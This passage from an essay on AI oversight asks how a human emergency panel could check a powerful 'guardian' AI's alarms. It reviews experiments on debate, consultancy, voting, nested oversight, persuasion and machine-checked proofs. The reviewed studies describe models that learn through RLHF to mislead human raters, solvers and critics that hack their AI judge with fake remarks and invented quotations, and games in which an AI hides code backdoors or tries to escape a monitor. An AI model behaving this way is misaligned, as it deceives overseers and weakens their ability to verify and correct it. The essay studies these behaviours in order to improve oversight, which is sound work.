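| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67%, 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, although the gain in the first fell from 14 points to 7 when the judge got simpler instructions. In the other two pairings, Elasky and colleagues ruled out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points.

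In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the failed pairings, the critic lacked that advantage, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said instead of testing it. No pairing met only one of these conditions, so the results don't show whether one would be enough. The debaters were better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairings, so that advantage alone did not ensure success. Elasky and colleagues also caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general law.

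Where debate worked, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than they did with consultancy, and rejected about as many of the right ones. For an emergency panel, this would mean accepting fewer false alarms without rejecting more true ones. But the judges' scores were also within three points of the critics' scores, and most of the critics' mistakes were endorsements of wrong answers. A panel would therefore be unlikely to do much better than the rival system acting as its critic, and if the rival endorses a false alarm, the panel probably will too.

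Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from rebuttals. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as those who read the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant did not make up for the lack of a critic. When two consultants each defended their own answer, judges did no better than with a single consultant in one pairing, and clearly worse in another.

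A single independent critique might suit a panel with only a few hours, because it takes less time than a long debate. But few objections to a forecast about a virus are as easy to check as an objection to a computer program, which a judge can test by working through the input that supposedly breaks the program. Elasky and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that their results extend to questions like the virus forecast.

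### Judges who start with the wrong belief

The members of an emergency panel would be humans with existing opinions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Participants first stated a general belief, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific claims, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. They chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

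Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, 38 (41.3%) were right before it and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. The debate was followed by 19 people switching to the right answer and 4 switching away from it.

The starting figure is below 50% because Carro and colleagues arranged for roughly half the participants to hold the wrong general belief, and people who think supersonic aircraft never existed will usually pick the wrong claim about banning them. The final figure, 53 out of 92, is not clearly better than chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%. People who began with the wrong general belief improved the most, from 20% to 44%, but still did worse than chance.

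In consultancy, the accuracy of 80 other participants fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, the largest increase in any of the single-judge experiments. A panel that heard only from the guardian might likewise become more confident in its decision without making a better one. The comparison with debate is uncertain, though, because 48 of the 80 people in consultancy held the right general belief, so the group started higher and had less room to improve. The gap between the final accuracies, 57.6% in debate and 48.8% in consultancy, could also be due to chance in groups this small.

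A larger set of judgments, on claims that people care more about, gave similar results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it, in 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Consultancy reduced accuracy most among people with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%, so starting with broadly correct opinions did not protect them from a misleading adviser.

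The panel's AI assistants might not judge debates any better. When Carro and colleagues used AI systems as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. When Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to hold the wrong general belief, its accuracy started at 13% and fell to 8% after the debate. Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds and beliefs, which reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for humans.

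### Panels and voting

Carro and colleagues also studied whether several judges do better than one. After collecting the data, they put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes, giving more weight to more confident members. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With an ordinary majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. The final results differed by only two groups, so the weighting may have added little.

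In a separate experiment, people discussed the debate in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. This suggests that members of an emergency panel should record their votes before they confer.

Voting helps because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each member is right 57.6% of the time, a majority of three will be right about 61% of the time, and a majority of about 115 will be right 95% of the time. But adding members makes a panel less accurate when each is right only 44% of the time, like the people who began with the wrong general belief. A majority of three will then be right about 42% of the time, and a majority of 115 about 12%. Even a well-informed panel would gain less than these figures suggest, because members who hear the same debate will share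 some mistakes.

The composition of a panel mattered more than its size for AI judges too. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not improve the accuracy of seven copies of the same model. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When copies disagreed, those in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, even when their own was right. A charter that required a unanimous panel might therefore lead the one member who had noticed a false alarm to go along with the others.

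### A lone guardian before a panel

Zhang and colleagues describe anyone deciding whether to accept a single AI system's answer as being in a consultancy. A panel reviewing a lone guardian's judgment is in the same position, and consultancy has usually done worse than debate.

The results of Rahman and colleagues show that a judge's agreement with a lone consultant may be weak evidence that the consultant is right. Judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of sessions when it argued for the truth and in 63% when it argued for a falsehood, so agreement was only about 1.3 times as likely when the consultant was right. If an emergency panel did no better, its approval would raise the chance that the less reliable guardian's alarm is genuine from 8.8% to about 11%.

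A real guardian would choose what to claim, whereas a consultant assigned its answer at random argues for a falsehood half the time. Kenton and colleagues call random assignment a weak baseline for this reason, and also tested consultants that chose their own answers. AI judges found these consultants equally convincing whether their answers were right or wrong. A panel like that would approve true and false alarms at the same rate, so its approval would not be evidence of an emergency. When a second system argued against the chosen answer, judges became slightly worse at accepting right answers and much better at rejecting wrong ones.

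*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a single AI adviser was equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure, but less persuasive for false claims when people were already confident of the truth. A panel would probably be unsure about a pathogen it had never heard of.

### What a verdict would be worth

The value of a panel's verdict depends on how reliable the guardian already is. The next table applies four of the accuracies above to the two guardians from the earlier calculation, whose alarms have a 49% and an 8.8% chance of being genuine before the panel reviews them. It assumes that the panel knows the guardian's false-alarm rate and is equally accurate on true and false alarms. The threshold for consent is again 9.1%, which assumes that the loss averted is ten times the harm of a false alarm.

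| Judges and their accuracy with debate | False-alarm rate of 1%: chance the alarm is genuine if the panel thinks it false | False-alarm rate of 10%: chance the alarm is genuine if the panel thinks it true |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, 57.6% | 41% | 12% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 70.1% | 29% | 18% |
| Michael and colleagues, 84% | 15% | 34% |
| Khan and colleagues, 88% | 12% | 41% |

With the more reliable guardian, every panel in the table should consent even after concluding that the alarm is false, because the panel's judgment is too weak to outweigh the guardian's record. The panel's veto is therefore empty in the sense defined earlier. A panel would need to be about 91% accurate to justify refusing. With the less reliable guardian, even the least accurate panel's verdict matters, because it raises the chance of a genuine alarm from just below the threshold to just above it.

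An emergency panel may not be as accurate as the judges in these experiments. The researchers used questions with settled answers, and Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate so that they could learn from their mistakes. A panel might never find out whether an alarm was true. Judges in most of the experiments also had no pressing deadline. Parrish and colleagues set a strict time limit, and the arguments didn't help their judges.

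Nobody in the experiments had anything serious at stake. Parrish and colleagues paid 40 cents for a correct answer, while a panel member who rejects a true claim might contribute to many deaths. Fear could make members more careful or more willing to believe the guardian, and the experiments don't show which. The debaters were also far below superintelligence. The strongest systems that Elasky and colleagues tested solved only about 60% of the puzzles on their own, so the results don't establish how well judges would do with much more capable debaters.

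The comparisons between designs are likely to carry over to other subjects better than the percentages. An opponent with access to omitted evidence can expose it in any subject, and people who vote separately avoid pressuring each other whatever they are voting on.

### Supplying a rival

In the experiments with hidden stories, both debaters could read the whole text, and software verified their quotations. To match those conditions, the guardian would have to give a rival system its intercepted messages and sensor readings, and someone other than the guardian would have to confirm that quoted excerpts were genuine.

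The rival would also have to be better than the panel at spotting false alarms. It is unclear whether it must be as capable as the guardian, because Elasky and colleagues always used a critic as capable as the proposer. Developers would need to build and test the rival before any emergency, since the few days before an attack would not be enough time. The night watchman's control over rival systems would make that harder.

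An independent opponent is harder to arrange for a real guardian than in a laboratory. Carro and colleagues could run two copies of one model and instruct them to disagree, but a copy of a dishonest guardian might only pretend to object. A separately trained system would be safer, but it could have its own reasons to block a true alarm, so the panel could not simply trust it.

The panel's members would need practice at testing objections instead of repeating them. Organisers could run drills with simulated alarms that they knew to be true or false, including some in which the rival wrongly supports the guardian. They could then measure how often the panel accepted false alarms and rejected true ones, which no experiment has yet done for emergency claims.

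## Experiments on wider capability gaps and persuasion

A panel that did well in drills with one AI system might do badly with a stronger one, or with one that had learned what convinces people. The experiments with weaker judges mostly measured accuracy at a fixed gap in ability. Other researchers have studied how oversight changes as the gap grows, and what happens when training rewards a system for winning its judge's approval.

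### Oversight as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a contest between a Guard and a Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard. AI systems played both roles in four games:

- In Mafia, one of six players is secretly a killer (the Houdini). The other five are Guards, who try to vote out the killer before it eliminates too many of them.
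- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard wins by choosing the right one.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard inspects the program.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays the company's monitor, and a third system narrates what happens.

The researchers turned the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. If the Guard's score is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's expected share of the points is 1/(1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>). A Guard whose score is 400 lower than the Houdini's can expect about 9% of the points, and one whose score is 800 lower can expect about 1%.

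In each game, each system had one score for playing Guard and another for playing Houdini. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two systems' answers. A 400-point gap in general ability gives the weaker side a 9% chance of winning only if the rules favour neither side and extra ability helps both equally.

Greater capability did not help the two sides equally in any of the four games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, but more capable Houdinis did not. Both sides improved with capability in Mafia, but the Guards improved faster. The Houdinis gained more only in Backdoor Code, because stronger ones more often managed to write a hidden flaw that worked. Working flaws written by stronger Houdinis were no more likely to escape detection. As Engels and colleagues describe this game, a Guard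 that called every program suspicious would always win, so the game tests whether an inspector catches bad programs but not whether it accepts good ones. An emergency panel has to accept true claims of an emergency as well as reject false ones.

Engels and colleagues also modelled nested oversight, in which humans use a system they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next, until they have a trusted system close to the strongest one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. They estimated that, with the best number of steps, the chance of overseeing a system 400 points stronger was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate's figure is much higher mainly because a judge who guesses will be right half the time.

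Whether extra steps help depends on how much the task favours the overseer. The table shows the results of their formula for a gap of 1,200 points, assuming each side's game score rises by one point for every point of general ability.

| Overseer's advantage over an equally able opponent | One step | Three steps of 400 points | Six steps of 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
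| 400 points | 1% | 12.5% | 19% |
| 800 points | 9% | 75% | 83% |

Nesting turns a likely failure into a likely success when checkers have a large advantage, but if they have none, every extra step adds another chance to fail. A panel should therefore look for tasks where checking is much easier than deceiving. Searching a freezer for a virus is probably one such task.

Even an 83% chance of winning each contest would not be enough for the overseer if the contest kept recurring and a single loss gave the guardian lasting power. The overseer would have about a 47% chance of winning four in a row.

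These numbers are a poor guide to superintelligence. The systems that Engels and colleagues tested had general scores between 1103 and 1377, so the widest gap was 274 points. Even the estimates for a 400-point gap assume that the trends continue beyond the data. Under their theory, the trends should eventually level off, as they would in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. If inspecting a building is like that, a superintelligence would gain little from its extra ability. But it might also deceive inspectors in a way that no tested system could have devised, and the results would then be far worse than the trends suggest. Nobody knows what score a superintelligence would have, and votes on Chatbot Arena partly measure which answers people like.

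### Learning to please the judge

A system that training has rewarded for being convincing doesn't need to be much more capable than its judge to mislead them. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what small models of that period learned from this training. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote programs, and people had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes for each program.

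Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and their programs 14 points more often. In one version of the question task, people approved 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. People's overall error rate rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but they learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people usually ran. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately planted bad behaviour, but it did no better than chance on these models.

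Suppose an emergency panel approves 80% of true alarms and 41% of false ones. In the earlier example, the less reliable guardian's alarms had an 8.8% chance of being genuine, and the panel's approval would raise that to about 16%. If the guardian learned to get 65% of its false alarms approved, approval would raise the chance only to about 11%. The panel might not notice that its verdicts had become less informative, because it would find the guardian more convincing.

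### Training systems to debate

A critic can make this kind of judge hacking less rewarding. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. They kept the correct answers out of the training, so they could use them to see when the judge accepted a wrong solution.

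When the model worked alone, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge or a critic, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, played by the same model, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the model trained on the right answers. The gain at the peak is small, but they think it matters more that accuracy stayed near the peak, because developers who don't know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training. A rebuttal from the solver also helped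 when the researchers weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, although Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals in debates without training.

But the critic can hack the judge too. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting objections to 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters in some such way. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and put its claims in capital letters despite a word limit.

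Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less encouraging result with a similar design in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment had almost mastered its easier problems before training began, so the two results may not conflict.

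Three of their findings would matter to anyone building a rival system to argue against a guardian:

- Telling the critic to be an honest broker, who confirms correct solutions, had no lasting effect. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because its reward came from rejections. A rival rewarded in this way would attack true alarms as well as false ones.
- A critic trained with the right answers learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, but made slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth. A rival might know that an alarm was false and still lose the argument.
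- In preliminary trials, critics that did not train alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. An old rival might not keep up with a guardian that was still learning.

The gap in ability here was modest. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself, and the solver reached about 75% at its best.

### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI persuader for about 14 minutes. They were not told which kind of persuader they had. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political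 chat, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI systems' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

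The debaters worked under favourable conditions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

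The AI systems' advantage seems to have come mostly from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Under these limits, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

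The accuracy of the claims mattered little. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had lied. But the policy proposals had no right answer, so the experiments don't show that an AI system can argue as successfully for a false alarm as for a true one. Members of an emergency panel would also have more reason to check what they heard than people in an online study.

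*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that earlier experiments also found factual detail to be the main source of AI persuasiveness, ahead of model size or tailoring the message to the listener. That gives some reason to doubt that persuasiveness will grow without limit as systems become more capable. It also suggests that the panel could limit how many claims the guardian makes and how quickly. A panel with time for 11 checks could cover more than half of 20 claims, but only about one in twenty of 200. Like the word limit on critics, this limit could stop an honest guardian from explaining a complicated threat.

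The AI systems' persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later. This fading would not help a panel that has to vote within days, but it is a reason to make emergency powers lapse unless the panel renews them, as in Ackerman's escalator, and to keep the guardian from talking to members between votes. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

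### When both sides are persuasive

Persuasive skill can also help a judge find the truth. In the experiments with hidden stories, Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. A skilled debater can make a true case clear and expose an opponent who is misleading the judge. Engels and colleagues' flat results for debaters are consistent with this, since extra skill gains a debater little if the opponent has it too.

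A lone guardian has no such opponent. Its position is closer to that of the AI systems in the persuasion experiments, which spoke to each listener unopposed. An opponent able to restore the balance would have to be another AI system rather than a human advocate, because Hackenburg and colleagues found little evidence that any individual human could match the AI systems they tested, and a superintelligence might be far more persuasive than those.

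Equally skilled debaters do not always lead judges to the right answer either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater sometimes used an argument aimed at people's biases, and judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases (62%). Judges seemed more accurate when they relied on physical evidence, though the sample was small. Obfuscated arguments are a separate problem, because even an equally capable opponent may be unable to find the flaw in them.

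### AI assistants and who vouches for them

Reviewers could have their own AI assistants. An assistant could list every claim in the guardian's file, compare each one with earlier statements and warn the panel about manipulative arguments. It would read far faster than a person, so a large number of claims would be less of a problem.

AI assistants have their own weaknesses. The fake remarks that fooled the judge in the mathematics experiment might look absurd to a human reader. A vivid story about a plague, however, might sway a human more than a machine. A panel of humans and AI assistants could catch more tricks than either group alone, but this has not worked reliably so far. Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate with two AI systems, and the people's accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that could be due to chance.

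Several assistants, like several judges, may share the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues describe a theoretical argument from *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues' own results partly support the argument. In panels of seven copies of one model, members in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6%. In panels of different models that were told to adopt different backgrounds, members gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%.

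Different models can share many errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well ten juries of three AI models judged whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes.

Someone also has to check that the assistants are trustworthy. If the guardian supplies or trains them, their agreement with it adds almost no evidence. The panel could choose an older system that humans have tested for years, but that system might be far less capable than the guardian, which would recreate the original capability gap. Nested oversight could close the gap, but developers would have to complete the chain before the guardian started its role and keep the guardian out of it afterwards. Even then, a dishonest assistant could behave well until a real emergency, just as a dishonest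 guardian could.

The panel can rely less on trust by asking for help it can check. If an assistant points to two pages on which the guardian contradicts itself, the members can read both pages. But if an assistant reports no flaw, they can't tell whether it saw one and didn't mention it. Assistants from several developers would help even if the panel didn't know which to trust, because it would take only one honest and capable assistant to point out the flaw.

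## Threats that outsiders can verify for themselves

A panel that can observe a threat for itself depends less on trusted assistants. Astronomers, seismologists and mathematicians regularly confirm discoveries that were very hard to make. Their experience gives some idea of how long confirmation takes and which parts of a claim it leaves unresolved.

### An asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting Earth

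On 27 December 2024, a NASA-funded telescope station in Chile reported a new asteroid, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and estimated that it was between 40 and 90 metres wide. On 29 January 2025, the European Space Agency, ESA (2025), put the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 at 1.2%, and warned that an asteroid of this size could severely damage the region it hit. Sky at Night Magazine lists how the estimate then changed:

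| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of impact |
|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.2% |
| 7 February | 2.3% |
| 17 February | 2.6% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.005% |

Astronomers expected the chance of impact to rise before it fell. ESA explained at the time that each new observation shrank the region where the asteroid might be on the possible impact date, so Earth filled a larger share of it. In a simplified example, if the possible positions form a line 83 Earth diameters long and are all equally likely, the chance of impact is 1.2%. If better data shorten the line to 32 Earth diameters and it still includes Earth, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the line no longer reaches Earth, the chance drops to almost zero.

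IAWN (2025), the International Asteroid Warning Network, names three groups that calculated the risk of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth in 2032: one at NASA, one at ESA, and NEODyS, a service that began at the University of Pisa. Their answers differed slightly, with NASA's highest estimate at 3.1% and ESA's at 2.8%, according to CBS News' *Odds of asteroid YR4 2024 hitting Earth in 2032*. The groups relied on the same evidence, because observatories around the world pool their measurements. Their agreement therefore guarded against mistakes in the calculation more than in the data. But false measurements would have been hard to maintain, since any astronomer with a large enough telescope could look for the asteroid. The Asteroid Institute, part of the non-governmental B612 Foundation, also searched archived observations for earlier traces of it.

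IAWN issued its final notification on 24 February, 59 days after the first report and six days after the estimated risk peaked. A full moon caused part of the delay by making the sky too bright to see such a faint object. The asteroid was also moving away, and Scientific American reported that it would fade from view after early May and return in 2028. If the risk had still been 3% in early May, the question could have stayed open for three years.

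Astronomers have found fewer than 20,000 of the roughly half a million asteroids of about this size, according to ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025). A guardian might well find one that humans had missed. It could tell observatories where to look, and they could confirm that the asteroid existed. They might need weeks longer to establish whether it would hit Earth.

An honest guardian could also report a 3.1% risk that then vanished within a week. A panel that had to decide on 18 February should have asked what it would lose by waiting. It would have lost very little, because the possible impact was almost eight years away.

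### Raw data on nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. Several countries that must ratify it have not done so, so it has not entered into force, but its monitoring network already operates. The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. A centre in Vienna collects the data and sends them to member states with its own analysis, so governments that distrust each other can work from the same raw records.

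On 12 February 2013, 94 of the network's seismic stations and two of its low-frequency sound stations detected an event in North Korea. Analysts could locate it by comparing when the vibrations reached each station. The vibrations also help to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces strong compression waves, while an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault and usually produces stronger surface waves for its size. Member states had the first data in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test.

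The vibrations could not show that the explosion was nuclear, since a large enough pile of conventional explosives would shake the ground in the same way. Radioactive gas can show this, but it has to escape from the rock and drift to a detector. Fifty-five days after the explosion, a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres away, detected two forms of xenon that nuclear fission produces. They decay at different speeds, and the ratio between them indicated that fission had occurred more than 50 days earlier. By then it was too late to tell from the gas whether the bomb had used uranium or plutonium.

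Experts can disagree about a small event even when they share the same data. In 2012, the Swedish physicist Lars-Erik De Geer argued that radioactive traces from 2010 came from small, unannounced North Korean nuclear tests. Seismologists re-examined the records and disagreed about whether there had been any explosion. The treaty organisation leaves each member state to judge what happened in such cases.

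The network can also detect a bomb only once it explodes. If the guardian claimed that a country had tested a weapon yesterday, other governments could check within hours. But the stations could not help them check a claim that the country had built a weapon and would use it untested.

### Proofs written by machines

A mathematical proof can be checked without a telescope or an air sample. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an unreleased AI system had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI published a written proof that it can, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

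Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and that translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. Mathematicians had worked on the question for about 90 years. Lean only checks the steps and does not have to find them, so its check is equally reliable however much cleverer the prover is than the people running Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said on the day that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

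Mathematicians took longer to understand the proof. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that they believed it was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. By November, Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, had written a more readable account in two parts. The second, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), reorganizes the argument, simplifies some of its steps and claims no original contribution. So people could follow the reasoning about two months after they had good grounds to accept its conclusion, and an emergency panel would have to act during that interval.

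The Lean check leaves two jobs for humans. One is to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. OpenAI's theorem is about a fluid pushed by an outside force. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out that this addresses two of the four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, but not the versions without a force. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the versions without a force are what most people mean by the problem. Someone who read only that a computer had verified the solution could easily think that it covered those versions too.

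A formal statement can also be true only because a term in it is badly defined. If no flow met the code's definition of "smooth flow", any claim about all smooth flows would be true. Lean also accepts "sorry" in place of a missing proof and lets users add their own assumptions, so reviewers must check that the final version contains neither. They need to read only the statement, its definitions and the list of assumptions, which is far less work than following 166 pages.

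The other job is to check whether the written explanation matches the code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the two differ. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different method. They argue that the Lean check shows that the theorem is true but gives no assurance about the written proof, though they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

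To show how this can happen, they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to turn this proof into Lean, ChatGPT supplied a correct proof that used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof was sound, but the argument that a person would have read was still wrong.

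Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. In the guardian's case, the mismatch would matter most if the panel relied on the explanation as well as the conclusion. The panel might accept a verified claim that an organism is dangerous, then choose a quarantine based on a written account of its spread that no computer had checked.

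### With and without a machine check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from its unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

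Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that the company revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

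Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is a little over 2%, but this counts only the problems people noticed in the first days. The press reports do not give separate error rates for results with and without Lean proofs. A Lean proof does clearly reduce the work a sceptic has to do, because she can run the check and read the statement instead of following a whole argument that a single wrong sign can ruin. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the results without Lean proofs.

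Outside mathematicians have confirmed much less about the manuscripts than about the Navier–Stokes theorem. An advisory group that OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the findings. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had sent them to him. Honest guardians also risk being ignored, since a panel that receives hundreds of unreadable files may overlook a true one.

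Outsiders can check least when the proof is withheld. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Only a committee of five physicists may decide when to release the 1,147-page proof, and Hindustan Times reports that they want to be convinced it is correct first. Until they release it, other mathematicians cannot test the company's claim.

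Machine-checked proofs could help an emergency panel verify some parts of a claim. The guardian could use Lean to prove something trivial, such as that 20 of the charter's 30 indicators are a majority, or something harder, such as that a program for simulating epidemics meets its specification. The panel could check a finished proof the same day. But a proof about the simulation would not show that its inputs are accurate. Facts about the world, such as what a freezer contains, enter a formal proof as assumptions, and people have to verify them in some other way.

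### Evidence that is dangerous to show

Some evidence, such as the genetic sequence of an engineered virus, might convince experts but be too dangerous to show. Zero-knowledge proofs, a tool from cryptography, partly solve this problem by convincing a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The earlier test with two vials works this way. The panel already knows which vial it chose each time, so it learns from correct answers only that the viruses differ.

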